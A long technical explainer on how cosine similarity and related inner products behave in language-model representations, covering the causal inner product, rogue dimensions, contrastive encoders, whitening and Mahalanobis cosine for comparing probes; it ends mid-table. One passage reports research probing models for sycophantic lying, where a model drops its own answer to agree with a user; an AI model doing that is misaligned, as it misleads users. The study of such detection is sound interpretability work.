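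*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and a longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, raised this objection to the papers by Park and colleagues. Both are posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Kiho Park, first author on the two papers, agreed in the comments that the original experiments had too few baselines and added new ones.

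### How much a near-zero cosine tells us

In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about 98% of random pairs fall between −0.05 and 0.05. Even if a perfect measure of meaning put every unrelated pair in that range, an unrelated pair would be only 1.02 times (1/0.98) as likely to fall there under that measure as under a random arrangement. A cosine of 0.3 between two related concepts would be much stronger evidence against a random arrangement, because it is more than 13 standard deviations from zero.

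Whitening fixes the typical size of the cosines between tokens. Write g(y) for the whitened vector of token y. The average of g(z)g(z)' over the vocabulary is the identity matrix, so

average of (g(y)'g(z))² over all pairs = average of g(y)'g(y) = d.

If the whitened vectors all have length √d, their average squared cosine is 1/d. Random vectors have the same average, and no set of vectors in d dimensions can have a lower one when the average includes each token paired with itself. The overall level of the cosines after whitening therefore depends only on the number of dimensions. Related tokens can still have high cosines, as long as other pairs have cosines slightly closer to zero to compensate.

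### Emotions, nonsense and random numbers

The critics reran the Gemma experiments with the original code but different categories. They had ChatGPT sort emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. They also made five nonsense categories of roughly 100 words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine".

Park and colleagues plotted tokens in the plane of the animal and mammal vectors to show the predicted right angles. The critics' plots for emotions and nonsense looked much the same. Words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, though the critics expected opposites to score below zero. Replacing Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones also produced the same plot for animals.

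The critics also found the predicted polytopes everywhere, because three category vectors form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost never do. Park replies that the theory makes a narrower prediction, that words gather at their category's corner. In Gemma, the words are slightly dispersed around the corners.

A reader of the longer post asked why anyone would expect the plots to look different. The words for mammals help determine both the mammal vector and the animal vector, so they score high on both by construction.

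### Six tokens and an invented hierarchy

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry* illustrates the problem with a model that has six tokens, a to f, and six coordinates. Whitening makes the six vectors orthogonal, whatever they were before, and we can take their length to be 1. Now call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). If each category's vector is the average of its members, blegg is (a + b + c)/3 and lant is a. Then

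- blegg'(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg'(lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube)'(lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The theory predicts the same right angles for animals and mammals, but the categories here are meaningless. Any other way of sorting the six tokens into a hierarchy would also produce right angles.

The post's own version mistakenly adds up the members instead of averaging them, which makes the first result 1 − 3 = −2. The definition of a category's length in Park and colleagues' paper requires the average. The post also doesn't subtract the mean. Doing so leaves the six vectors in only five dimensions, with a cosine of −1/5 between any two. The three results still hold because subtracting the mean lowers every dot product by the same amount.

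Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, far too many for their vectors to be mutually orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions. But most pairs of random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so an invented hierarchy should still satisfy the theorems approximately.

### Why shared words produce right angles

High dimension alone does not produce the right angle between a parent category's vector and the difference "child minus parent". If the parent and child vectors were orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine between the parent and that difference would be −0.71. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found cosines far from zero when they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category.

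The right angle in the six-token model comes from shared members. Suppose a parent has N words and its child has n of them, and all the whitened word vectors are orthogonal with squared length d. With averages as category vectors,

child'parent = nd/(nN) = d/N and parent'parent = Nd/N² = d/N,

so (child − parent)'parent = 0 for any choice of words. Park and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling Gemma's unembedding vectors among the words. This is like having a child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The cosines stayed close to zero, as the critics would predict.

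Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. For a shuffled parent with 100 words and a child with 50, the samples have 70 and 35 words, with about 24.5 in common. The dot product of the two vectors is still 24.5d/(35 × 70) = d/100, but the parent's squared length rises to d/70. The cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector is then −0.24. In the experiment, this cosine was about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors and close to zero for the real ones.

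Real categories can pass this test because their words have something in common. If a shared "animal" component made up a tenth of each word's squared length, the cosine in the example would shrink from −0.24 to −0.08. The split-data result therefore refutes the critics' conclusion that the right angles are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimension, although their criticism of the original plots still stands.

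Near-orthogonality in Gemma may only reflect how people use words, so the result doesn't show that the model uses these right angles to control what it writes. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* ran the same test on vectors built from a formula in which two words occur together less often the further apart they are in WordNet. The formula contains nothing about steering or prediction, yet the parent–child cosines were close to zero, and shuffling the parents moved the cosines well away from zero.

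### Joy and sadness

Park also found a mistake in the emotion test. The caption of the critics' plot described the difference between sadness and joy, but the plot showed the plane of the sadness vector and the vector for all emotions, and used no estimate of a joy vector. When Park estimated both the joy and sadness vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22, about ten standard deviations above zero. The cosine between the sadness vector and the sadness-minus-joy vector was 0.68, far from the zero implied by the right angle in the caption.

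So joy and sadness are neither orthogonal nor opposite in Gemma. The theory predicts a positive cosine for two kinds of emotion, just as it does for mammal and bird, because both vectors contain the vector for their parent concept. A better test of opposition, which neither side reports, would subtract the emotion vector from both before taking the cosine. Any two of six evenly spaced emotions would then have a cosine of −0.2, so joy and sadness would need a clearly lower value to count as opposites.

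The critics also relay an argument that Park's team made by email. It holds that joy and sadness are causally separable, so some contexts should make both joyful and sad words more likely, and there is no reason to expect a negative cosine. The point about contexts is right, since "She was overcome with" makes both "joy" and "grief" more likely than "gravel". Separability is more doubtful because it would require words that are both joyful and sad, and English has few besides "bittersweet". It seems more natural to treat joy and sadness as siblings, as the cosine of 0.22 also suggests.

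A model can be steered both ways between joy and sadness even if their vectors are orthogonal, by adding or subtracting the difference between the vectors. The critics argue that such steering is impossible because subtracting joy would not produce sadness, but this objection applies only to steering with the joy vector alone. If joy is (1, 0) and sadness is (0, 1), adding α(1, −1) to a context vector raises the log odds of a joyful word over a sad one by 2α, and subtracting it lowers them by 2α. The theory already represents a contrast between two categories as a difference of this kind.

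### Which tests can real categories pass and shuffled ones fail?

A useful test gives different results for real and shuffled vectors. Park and colleagues report these results for noun categories in Gemma-2B:

| Test | Shuffled vectors | Real vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Child minus parent against parent, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same, with a separate 70% sample for each category | About −0.2 | Near 0 |
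| Cosine between siblings, such as mammal and bird | Near 0 | Clearly positive |
| Score of held-out words on their category's vector | Near 0 | Near 1 |

The last three tests distinguish real categories from shuffled ones. Shuffled siblings are nearly orthogonal because they usually share no words, so a high cosine between real siblings must come from the vectors themselves.

Held-out words matter for the same reason as the left-out word pairs in LLaMA-2. In the example with orthogonal word vectors, each member's dot product with the category average is d/N, which is also the average's squared length, so every member scores 1, even in a nonsense category. A word left out of the average would have an expected score of 0, with a standard deviation of √(N/d), or 0.22 for a category of 100 words. Real held-out words score near 1, which random vectors could not achieve.

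Park and colleagues ran leave-one-out tests on word pairs in LLaMA-2, and Marinov and colleagues ran them in newer models. These tests also meet this standard for most concepts. They show that words with a common meaning share a direction, but only the split-data test directly supports the angles that the causal inner product assigns.

### Interventions

Changing a model's behaviour should be stronger evidence than measuring angles, but the published test for categories is weaker than it looks. It covered three cases, including steering from plant to animal. Each case involved two shifts in log odds, one between words of two parent categories and one between words of two child categories.

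| Vector added | Shift between parents | Child categories | Shift between children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal, reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal, food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete, player | −0.15 |

Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from the same words whose odds they then measured. The average shift can't exceed the distance between the two parents' average whitened vectors. For shuffled categories with N₁ and N₂ words, this distance is about √(d/N₁ + d/N₂), or 9.0 when both have 50 words, the smallest category size in the study. Larger categories would give a smaller distance. The shifts of 9.83 and 14.42 are therefore larger than chance would produce. The shift of 5.13 is larger than chance would produce only if the plant and animal categories have more than about 156 words each.

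The small shifts between children are not informative, because shuffled categories would also give an average of zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 across word pairs. The standard deviations in the experiment were between 1.1 and 1.5. A shuffled control, or a test on held-out words, would make the intervention much more convincing.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) sets a higher standard than showing that a method can recover and steer the relation between a concept and its parent. It adds a causal test of whether an edit fits with the rest of the hierarchy. For example, if an edit turned Babe Ruth from a baseball player into a violinist, the model should also stop treating him as an athlete.

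### Applying the same standard to ordinary cosine

Ordinary cosine puts most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 nearly at right angles, but this is weak evidence for it, just as it is for the causal cosine. Its failure to do so in Gemma is more informative, because even random directions would have cosines near zero unless the vectors' variance were very uneven across dimensions. The causal cosine's success in Gemma is less impressive, because whitening removes uneven variance whatever the words mean, so directions built from random word pairs would also be nearly orthogonal.

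Related concepts provide better evidence that ordinary cosine reflects meaning. In the small models trained with Coupled Adam, the correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of word similarity reached 0.57. If all the cosines were noise around zero, the correlation should be near zero.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry* provides a test that both geometries pass in Gemma. It samples trees of 15 words from WordNet, with two children under every word above the bottom level, and computes the dot products between the words' vectors. It then compares the k strongest directions in this matrix with the k predicted from distances in the tree. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and k/15 on average for unrelated directions. If all 15 vectors were orthogonal, no direction would be stronger than another and the match would be no better than chance. Gemma's vectors matched the predictions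 substantially better than shuffled vectors did, and the conclusion was similar with and without whitening.

In LLaMA-2, the causal cosine picked up the overlap between English/French and French/German that ordinary cosine missed. This seemed a clear advantage, but shared words complicate this result too. Suppose every word has a random vector, all vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and both lists use the same French words. The French vectors then enter the two averages with opposite signs, so the cosine between the directions is −0.5 even though the vectors contain no information about language. Using different French words in each list would remove this effect. The overlaps that Marinov and colleagues found between pairs with a common language need the same control.

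Steering experiments could also compare the two measures directly. Under the causal inner product, steering with Σ⁻¹γ_W should change a concept with fewer side effects than steering with the unembedding direction γ_W. The tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma steered only with Σ⁻¹γ_W, so they do not show whether it works better than γ_W.

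## Does cosine similarity work on hidden states and sentence embeddings?

Cosine similarity works well on sentence embeddings trained to be compared by cosine, but poorly on the raw hidden states of many language models. In those hidden states, a few coordinates can be so large that almost any two vectors have high cosine similarity. Simple corrections often improve results on raw hidden states, but can worsen them on embeddings already trained for cosine comparison.

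Search, clustering and duplicate detection all compare hidden states or sentence embeddings, so these vectors matter more in practice than unembedding vectors. The results for unembedding vectors don't extend to them, because the proofs about the causal inner product cover only the last layer, not the middle layers or an average over all the tokens in a text. Next-token training never uses such an average, so it doesn't optimize the average to be useful.

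### How one large coordinate pushes cosines towards 1

Suppose every vector has the same value c in its first coordinate, and the remaining coordinates of each vector have length r. If the remaining parts of two vectors have cosine s, the full vectors have cosine

(c² + sr²)/(c² + r²).

With r = 1 and c = 3, two otherwise unrelated vectors (s = 0) have a cosine of 0.9, and two closely related vectors (s = 0.8) have a cosine of 0.98. With c = 10, the values are 0.990 and 0.998. A larger c pushes both cosines towards 1, but the related pair still has the higher cosine.

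A coordinate with a large mean makes cosines hard to interpret, and if its variance is also large, it can make the ranking wrong. Suppose the large coordinate is 3 in vectors A and B but 1 in vector C, and r is still 1. If A and B are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.9. If the remaining parts of A and C have a cosine of 0.8, the full vectors have a cosine of 3.8/(√10 × √2) = 0.85, so the unrelated pair ranks first.

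### Narrow cones and rogue dimensions

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and the older network ELMo also had averages well above zero in nearly every layer. Ethayarajh described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone and subtracted the average from each cosine before interpreting it. If random words average 0.99, two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair of random words.

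In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the cone to a few coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random token pairs. In layer 11 of XLNet, a 2019 language model, the average cosine was 0.98, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed over 99% of it. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates contributed 97% of the average. In word2vec, no coordinate contributed more than about 3%.

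The largest coordinate in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180, while the others have a standard deviation of 0.77. If this coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.986. But it varies a great deal, so it also affects the similarity ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed it, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. Removing three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer gave 23%, compared with 99% for word2vec.

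The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity matter much less for the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates changed the predictions very little. This is possible because a coordinate can be large in the hidden state while the weights that multiply it are small. The same freedom to rescale leaves the raw cosines of token vectors undetermined. These rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

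### Massive activations in Llama

Llama models have even larger values, but at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values of up to 2,622 in a middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. These values occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such values are still widespread in language models, and that a single input coordinate to one feed-forward layer controls whether they appear.

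Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but the model's accuracy depends on them. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average values, accuracy on a set of benchmarks went from 68.95% to 68.94%. Setting four of them to zero reduced accuracy to 36.75%.

Most tokens have no massive activation, so most cosines between single tokens are unaffected. Averaging over a text, however, carries the large values into the text's embedding. Suppose one token in a 20-token text has values of 2,600 and 1,500 in the two coordinates, and the other tokens have values near zero there. The averages are 130 and 75. If the other coordinates of the average have a typical size of 0.5, their combined length is 32, and two unrelated texts of this kind have a cosine of about 0.96. For texts of 200 tokens, the same calculation gives 0.18, so the cosine depends partly on text length.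 Leaving the affected tokens out of the average avoids this, and averages from the last few layers should be less affected because the massive activations shrink there.

### What angles between late hidden states measure

In the later layers, the angle between two hidden states is related to the model's next-token predictions. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, compared hidden states near the ends of Wikipedia passages, using 1,000 passages for each of several conditions, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions differed at the same positions. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the angle between the hidden states of different tokens was unrelated to the difference in predictions. In roughly the last third of the layers, smaller angles went with more similar predictions. Euclidean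 distance had no stable relation to the predictions at any depth.

They also changed the model's hidden states as it answered questions such as which month comes four months after May. In late layers, turning the last token's hidden state towards the direction for another month, without changing its length, shifted the answer towards that month. Changing only the length had no effect.

Comparing hidden states by cosine makes sense near the output, where the direction of the context vector determines which tokens rank highest. But contexts that lead to similar predictions can have different meanings. "My sister was born in" and "The treaty was signed in" can both be followed by a place or a year, although they have little else in common. A high cosine between their last hidden states would correctly reflect the similarity in what comes next, but it would be misleading in a search for related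 texts.

### When do other measures beat cosine?

Parupudi's comparison of nineteen measures on nineteen encoders also shows when another simple measure does better than cosine. It covers seven datasets, and each score is the rank correlation between a measure and the labels. The study divides the encoders by the share of total variance in their largest-variance coordinate. The nine with more than 1% count as crowded, and the other ten as well spread. "Gain" is the best alternative's improvement over cosine.

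| Dataset | Task | Cosine, crowded | Gain, crowded | Cosine, well spread | Gain, well spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity | 0.479 | 0.087 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| SICK-R | Similarity | 0.500 | 0.042 | 0.774 | 0.002 |
| STS16 | Similarity | 0.510 | 0.064 | 0.810 | 0.001 |
| Quora | Paraphrase | 0.396 | 0.043 | 0.593 | 0.000 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 0.142 | 0.030 | 0.236 | 0.000 |
| SNLI | Inference | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.458 | 0.002 |
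| MultiNLI | Inference | 0.153 | 0.053 | 0.489 | −0.001 |

The best alternative measure beat cosine by an average of 0.055 on crowded encoders and 0.001 on well-spread ones. Choosing the best alternative after seeing the results exaggerates the gain only slightly, because rank correlation alone gained 0.053. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks, so a coordinate of 180 counts only as the largest, no matter how far it is above the rest. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, gained 0.028. The plain dot product did worst, scoring 0.152 below cosine on crowded encoders.

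The share of variance in an encoder's largest coordinate predicted the encoder's gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 and a linear correlation of 0.95 (0.91 without GPT-2, which had 41% of its variance in one coordinate). The average cosine of random pairs was a weaker predictor, with a linear correlation of 0.69, because a shared mean can raise the average while hardly affecting the ranking. This is the case for E5-large, whose random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70 even though its largest coordinate has only 0.2% of the variance.

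Parupudi also rules out several other explanations. Model size does not explain the difference in gains, since Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral only 0.004, although both have about 7 billion parameters. Scaling all vectors to length one made almost no difference. The relation between variance share and gain also remained after controlling for how well cosine did initially.

To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. On the crowded encoders, this raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the best alternative's advantage by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

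Removing the dominant directions closed only about a third of the gap between crowded encoders and well-spread ones, which averaged 0.602 with cosine. Those directions are therefore only part of the problem.

Most of the well-spread encoders had contrastive training and most of the crowded ones did not, so training could explain the gain. In two encoders, however, the gain follows geometry rather than training. The alternatives help E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite contrastive training, but they don't help multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model that is well spread. Both are fairly close to the 1% threshold, at 2.6% and 0.5%. Stronger evidence is that the variance share still predicted the gain among the nine crowded encoders, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

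Unlike cosine, the rank-based measure depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the vectors would spread the dominant direction over many coordinates and probably remove much of the measure's advantage. Removing the dominant directions is safer because the result doesn't depend on the axes.

Parupudi's models include Mistral and Qwen but not Llama. Some indirect evidence suggests that Llama belongs with the crowded encoders. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) measured how evenly LLaMA-2's sentence embeddings vary and found a value close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

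### How contrastive training makes cosine meaningful

Contrastive training puts cosine into the loss, so the network learns vectors for which cosine works. Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*, describe how they turned Llama-3.1-8B into an encoder in this way:

1. They removed the restriction that lets each token use information only from earlier tokens.
2. For each training example, the network reads a query, a matching document and one or more documents that don't match. It averages the final hidden states of each text into a vector with 4,096 coordinates.
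3. Training adjusts all the network's weights to reduce the contrastive loss, which is the negative logarithm of the match's softmax probability, with cosines divided by τ in place of logits.

Suppose τ = 0.05 and there is one non-matching document. If the match has a cosine of 0.8 and the other document 0.6, the match gets a probability of 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If a large shared coordinate raises the cosines to 0.99 and 0.98, the probability is only 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. Training therefore favours vectors that give matches a clearly higher cosine than non-matches.

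A non-matching document affects training in proportion to the probability the network assigns it, so documents that are easy to rule out have little effect. Babakhin and colleagues used two existing encoders to find non-matching documents that resemble a match. They excluded any whose similarity to the query was at least 95% of the true match's, because these might also be correct answers. The training set had about 16 million pairs.

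The loss depends on the differences between cosines, not on their overall level. Cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 give the same loss as 0.8 and 0.6, because adding the same amount to every cosine cancels in the softmax. A small τ also lets training succeed with small differences. At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 makes the matching document about 22,000 times as probable as the other document. This helps explain how E5-large can be a good encoder even though its random pairs average 0.70, and why the same cosine corresponded to very different human ratings in the encoders Tacheny compared.

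The meaning of cosine similarity also depends on the training pairs. In search, a question should match a passage that answers it, even though the two don't mean the same thing. Babakhin and colleagues put an instruction before the text to specify the task, so the same sentence can have different vectors for different tasks. The unit-sphere defence of cosine, even where it applies, doesn't determine which texts should count as matches.

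### Results for Llama-based encoders

Babakhin and colleagues' encoder ranked first on a multilingual benchmark of 131 tasks in October 2025. It scored 79.4 on the sentence-similarity tasks, slightly below Qwen3-Embedding-8B's 81.1. In tests on a smaller encoder built from Llama-3.2-1B, four ways of choosing the non-matching texts produced similarity scores in a narrow range, from 75.4 to 76.0.

Adding a training stage before the contrastive one improves benchmark scores modestly. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) reports that the extra stage raised a Llama-3.2-1B encoder's average score on an embedding benchmark by 1.25 points, to 62.24. The Llama-3.1-8B version scored 65.30, compared with 65.01 for LLM2Vec, an earlier method for turning language models into encoders.

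By 2026, dedicated encoders matched much more expensive general-purpose models at judging sentence similarity. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 88.8 on ten similarity datasets and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.5. Gemini scored much higher on retrieval, 64.5 to 50.3, so good similarity scores don't guarantee equally good search results.

Contrastive training doesn't always lower the average cosine. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, studied LLM2Vec versions of LLaMA-2-7B and a pruned Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters. Letting tokens use information from later tokens raised the average cosine between random words in the pruned model. Contrastive training without labelled pairs then lowered it, while training with labelled pairs raised it further. (The conclusion says that using later tokens makes the vectors more isotropic,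 which contradicts these results.)

Cosine nevertheless became more useful after both kinds of contrastive training. Feng and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell if a word had the same sense in two sentences, given only the cosine between its two vectors. With the pruned Llama model, the classifier did better after either kind of training than any method they tried with BERT. The result for labelled pairs is another sign that a high average cosine can be harmless.

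### Centring, removing directions and whitening

Several corrections modify the network's vectors without changing the network itself. These include centring, whitening and two methods in between. Standardising centres the vectors and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. "All-but-the-top" centres them and removes the few directions with the most variance.

Centring is enough when high cosines come mainly from a large mean that the vectors share. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.98 between random sentences in a new Turkish encoder, although the direction with the most variance accounts for only 8% of the total variance. Almost all of the high average must therefore come from the mean, and subtracting it should bring the average close to zero.

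Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections, except whitening, against human ratings of word similarity. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. Standardising was the most reliable correction and improved the results in nearly all layers. It also removed most of the apparent decline in quality towards the last layers, so those layers still contained the information about meaning, but the rogue dimensions had kept it from showing in the cosine similarities.

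Whitening gives more mixed results. Forooghi and colleagues tested it on sentence embeddings from eight models. It improved similarity scores for BERT and LLaMA, but generally not for models already fine-tuned to produce sentence embeddings. This fits Parupudi's finding that removing strong directions slightly harms encoders whose embeddings are well spread.

Whitening lowered average classification accuracy in every model. For LLaMA-2, it fell from 81.4% to 66.4%. The drop is not evidence about cosine similarity, because the classifiers took the vectors themselves as input. A linear classifier can in principle undo an invertible whitening by adjusting its weights, so the drop probably has another cause.

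Too little data is a likely reason that whitening lowered LLaMA-2's accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 28 points on two datasets with 3,777 and 5,956 texts, but by only 10 to 12 points on the four with more than 8,000. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has no inverse if it is estimated from only 3,777 texts. With 5,956 texts, the largest estimated variance would be about 115 times the smallest even if the data were perfectly isotropic, and whitening would magnify the noise in the weakest directions. The smallest dataset doesn't fit this pattern, but its accuracy was only 72% before whitening.

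*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that more even variance has often improved similarity scores but does not necessarily help with clustering.

### Whitening sentence embeddings is not the causal inner product

The causal inner product and the whitening of sentence embeddings both use the inverse of a covariance matrix. For the causal inner product, the matrix is Σ, the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. For whitening, it is C, the covariance of the sentence embeddings over a sample of texts.

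For context vectors, the causal inner product uses Σ instead of Σ⁻¹, so it can have the opposite effect to whitening with C. Suppose Σ and C are both diag(4, 1), which could happen if training has balanced the two sides. The context vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. Their causal cosine is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, but their cosine after whitening with C is (1/4 − 1)/(1/4 + 1) = −0.6.

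Whitening sentence embeddings also has a different purpose from the causal inner product. It only evens out the variance in the sample and isn't based on any claim about concepts. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes cosine as becoming "geometrically meaningful" after whitening, but equal variances alone don't make the angles reflect meaning. C also depends on the sample, so the same two sentences can have a different cosine when C is estimated from legal contracts than when it is estimated from news reports.

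Success with one method is therefore not evidence that the other works. Whitening improved the similarity scores of LLaMA's sentence embeddings, but *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that applying Park and colleagues' whitening to token embeddings reduced agreement with human ratings of words on 28 scales.

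## Can a single inner product serve every purpose?

No single inner product serves every purpose, because different questions require different covariance matrices. Whether a classifier will work on new data depends on the covariance of that data. How much a small change in a context vector changes the model's output depends on the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The causal inner product uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors with all tokens weighted equally. It is not exactly right for either question, but it is the same in every context.

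### Comparing probes by their outputs

A linear probe with weights w computes w'x from each hidden state x, for example to detect whether a statement is true. People often take the cosine of two probes' weight vectors to see whether the probes detect the same thing, but a component of a weight vector affects how the output varies only if the hidden states vary along that component's direction.

The Mahalanobis cosine takes this into account. If C is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, the Mahalanobis cosine of two probes w and v is

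w'Cv / (√(w'Cw) √(v'Cv)).

If we subtract the mean from the data, C is the average of xx'. The covariance of the two probes' outputs, w'x and v'x, is then the average of w'xx'v, which is w'Cv, and their variances are w'Cw and v'Cv. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two outputs on the test data, much as the causal cosine is a correlation between concept scores over the vocabulary.

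For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the first coordinate of the hidden states has variance 100 and the second has variance 1, their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The weights look nearly opposite, but the probes' outputs mostly agree because both depend mainly on the first coordinate.

### Does a probe transfer to other data?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used this measure to compare truthfulness probes in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

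They then tested each probe on the other datasets and measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth, but one trained on sycophantic lying scored only 0.60 on definitional truth. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, whether or not the probes transferred well.

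The Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and one trained on the target dataset predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five types of data, R² stayed above 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine but fell as low as 0.01 for the ordinary one. However, R² measures the fit to a straight line, and the ordinary cosine ranked the pairs better, with a squared rank correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.75 for the Mahalanobis cosine.

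Ying and colleagues attribute the gap to the data's low effective dimension, which is below 100 in a space of 8,192 coordinates. Suppose two probes share a useful part of length 1, and each has an unrelated part of length 3 in directions where the data barely vary. Their ordinary cosine is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although their outputs are almost identical.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to 24 datasets and two more models:

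| Model and datasets | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender classification | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

This result requires the full covariance matrix. Using only the variance of each coordinate lowered R² to 0.44 for truthfulness in the 70-billion-parameter model and to 0.002 for general language tasks.

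### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

The follow-up also proves why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer. Take two equally large classes whose means differ by m, and let S be the average covariance within a class. The overall covariance is then C = S + mm'/4. The best linear probe is v = S⁻¹m, and Cv is a multiple of m. The Mahalanobis cosine of any probe w with v therefore depends on w'm, the difference between w's mean outputs on the two classes.

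Let s be that distance divided by √(w'Sw), the typical spread of w's output within a class. If v separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). If the outputs within each class follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities level off as s grows, and the two bends nearly cancel:

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line: 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
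|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When v separates the classes this well, its output is almost the same as the class label. The quantity s/√(4 + s²) is the correlation between w's output and the label. A probe whose outputs correlate with the right answers will score well, so the result is less surprising than an R² of 0.98 makes it look.

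The method also needs labelled data from the target domain to train v, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. It is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels and suggest finding v without them in future work.

The relation weakens if v is not close to the best probe. When the reference was the difference between the class means, a common choice of probe, R² fell to 0.79.

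### Why one measure uses the covariance and the other its inverse

The Mahalanobis cosine uses C, while the causal inner product uses Σ⁻¹, because the two covariances relate differently to the vectors being compared. A probe w is applied to hidden states, and C is the covariance of those hidden states. If a change of coordinates turns each hidden state x into Bx, the probe must become B⁻ᵀw to keep the same outputs. C becomes BCBᵀ, so wᵀCv is unchanged for any two probes w and v. The causal inner product compares differences between unembedding vectors, and Σ is the covariance of those same unembedding vectors. A change of coordinates transforms the differences and the vectors that define Σ in the same way, so the inner product needs Σ⁻¹ to stay unchanged.

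| Vectors to compare | Covariance | Matrix in the inner product |
|---|---|---|
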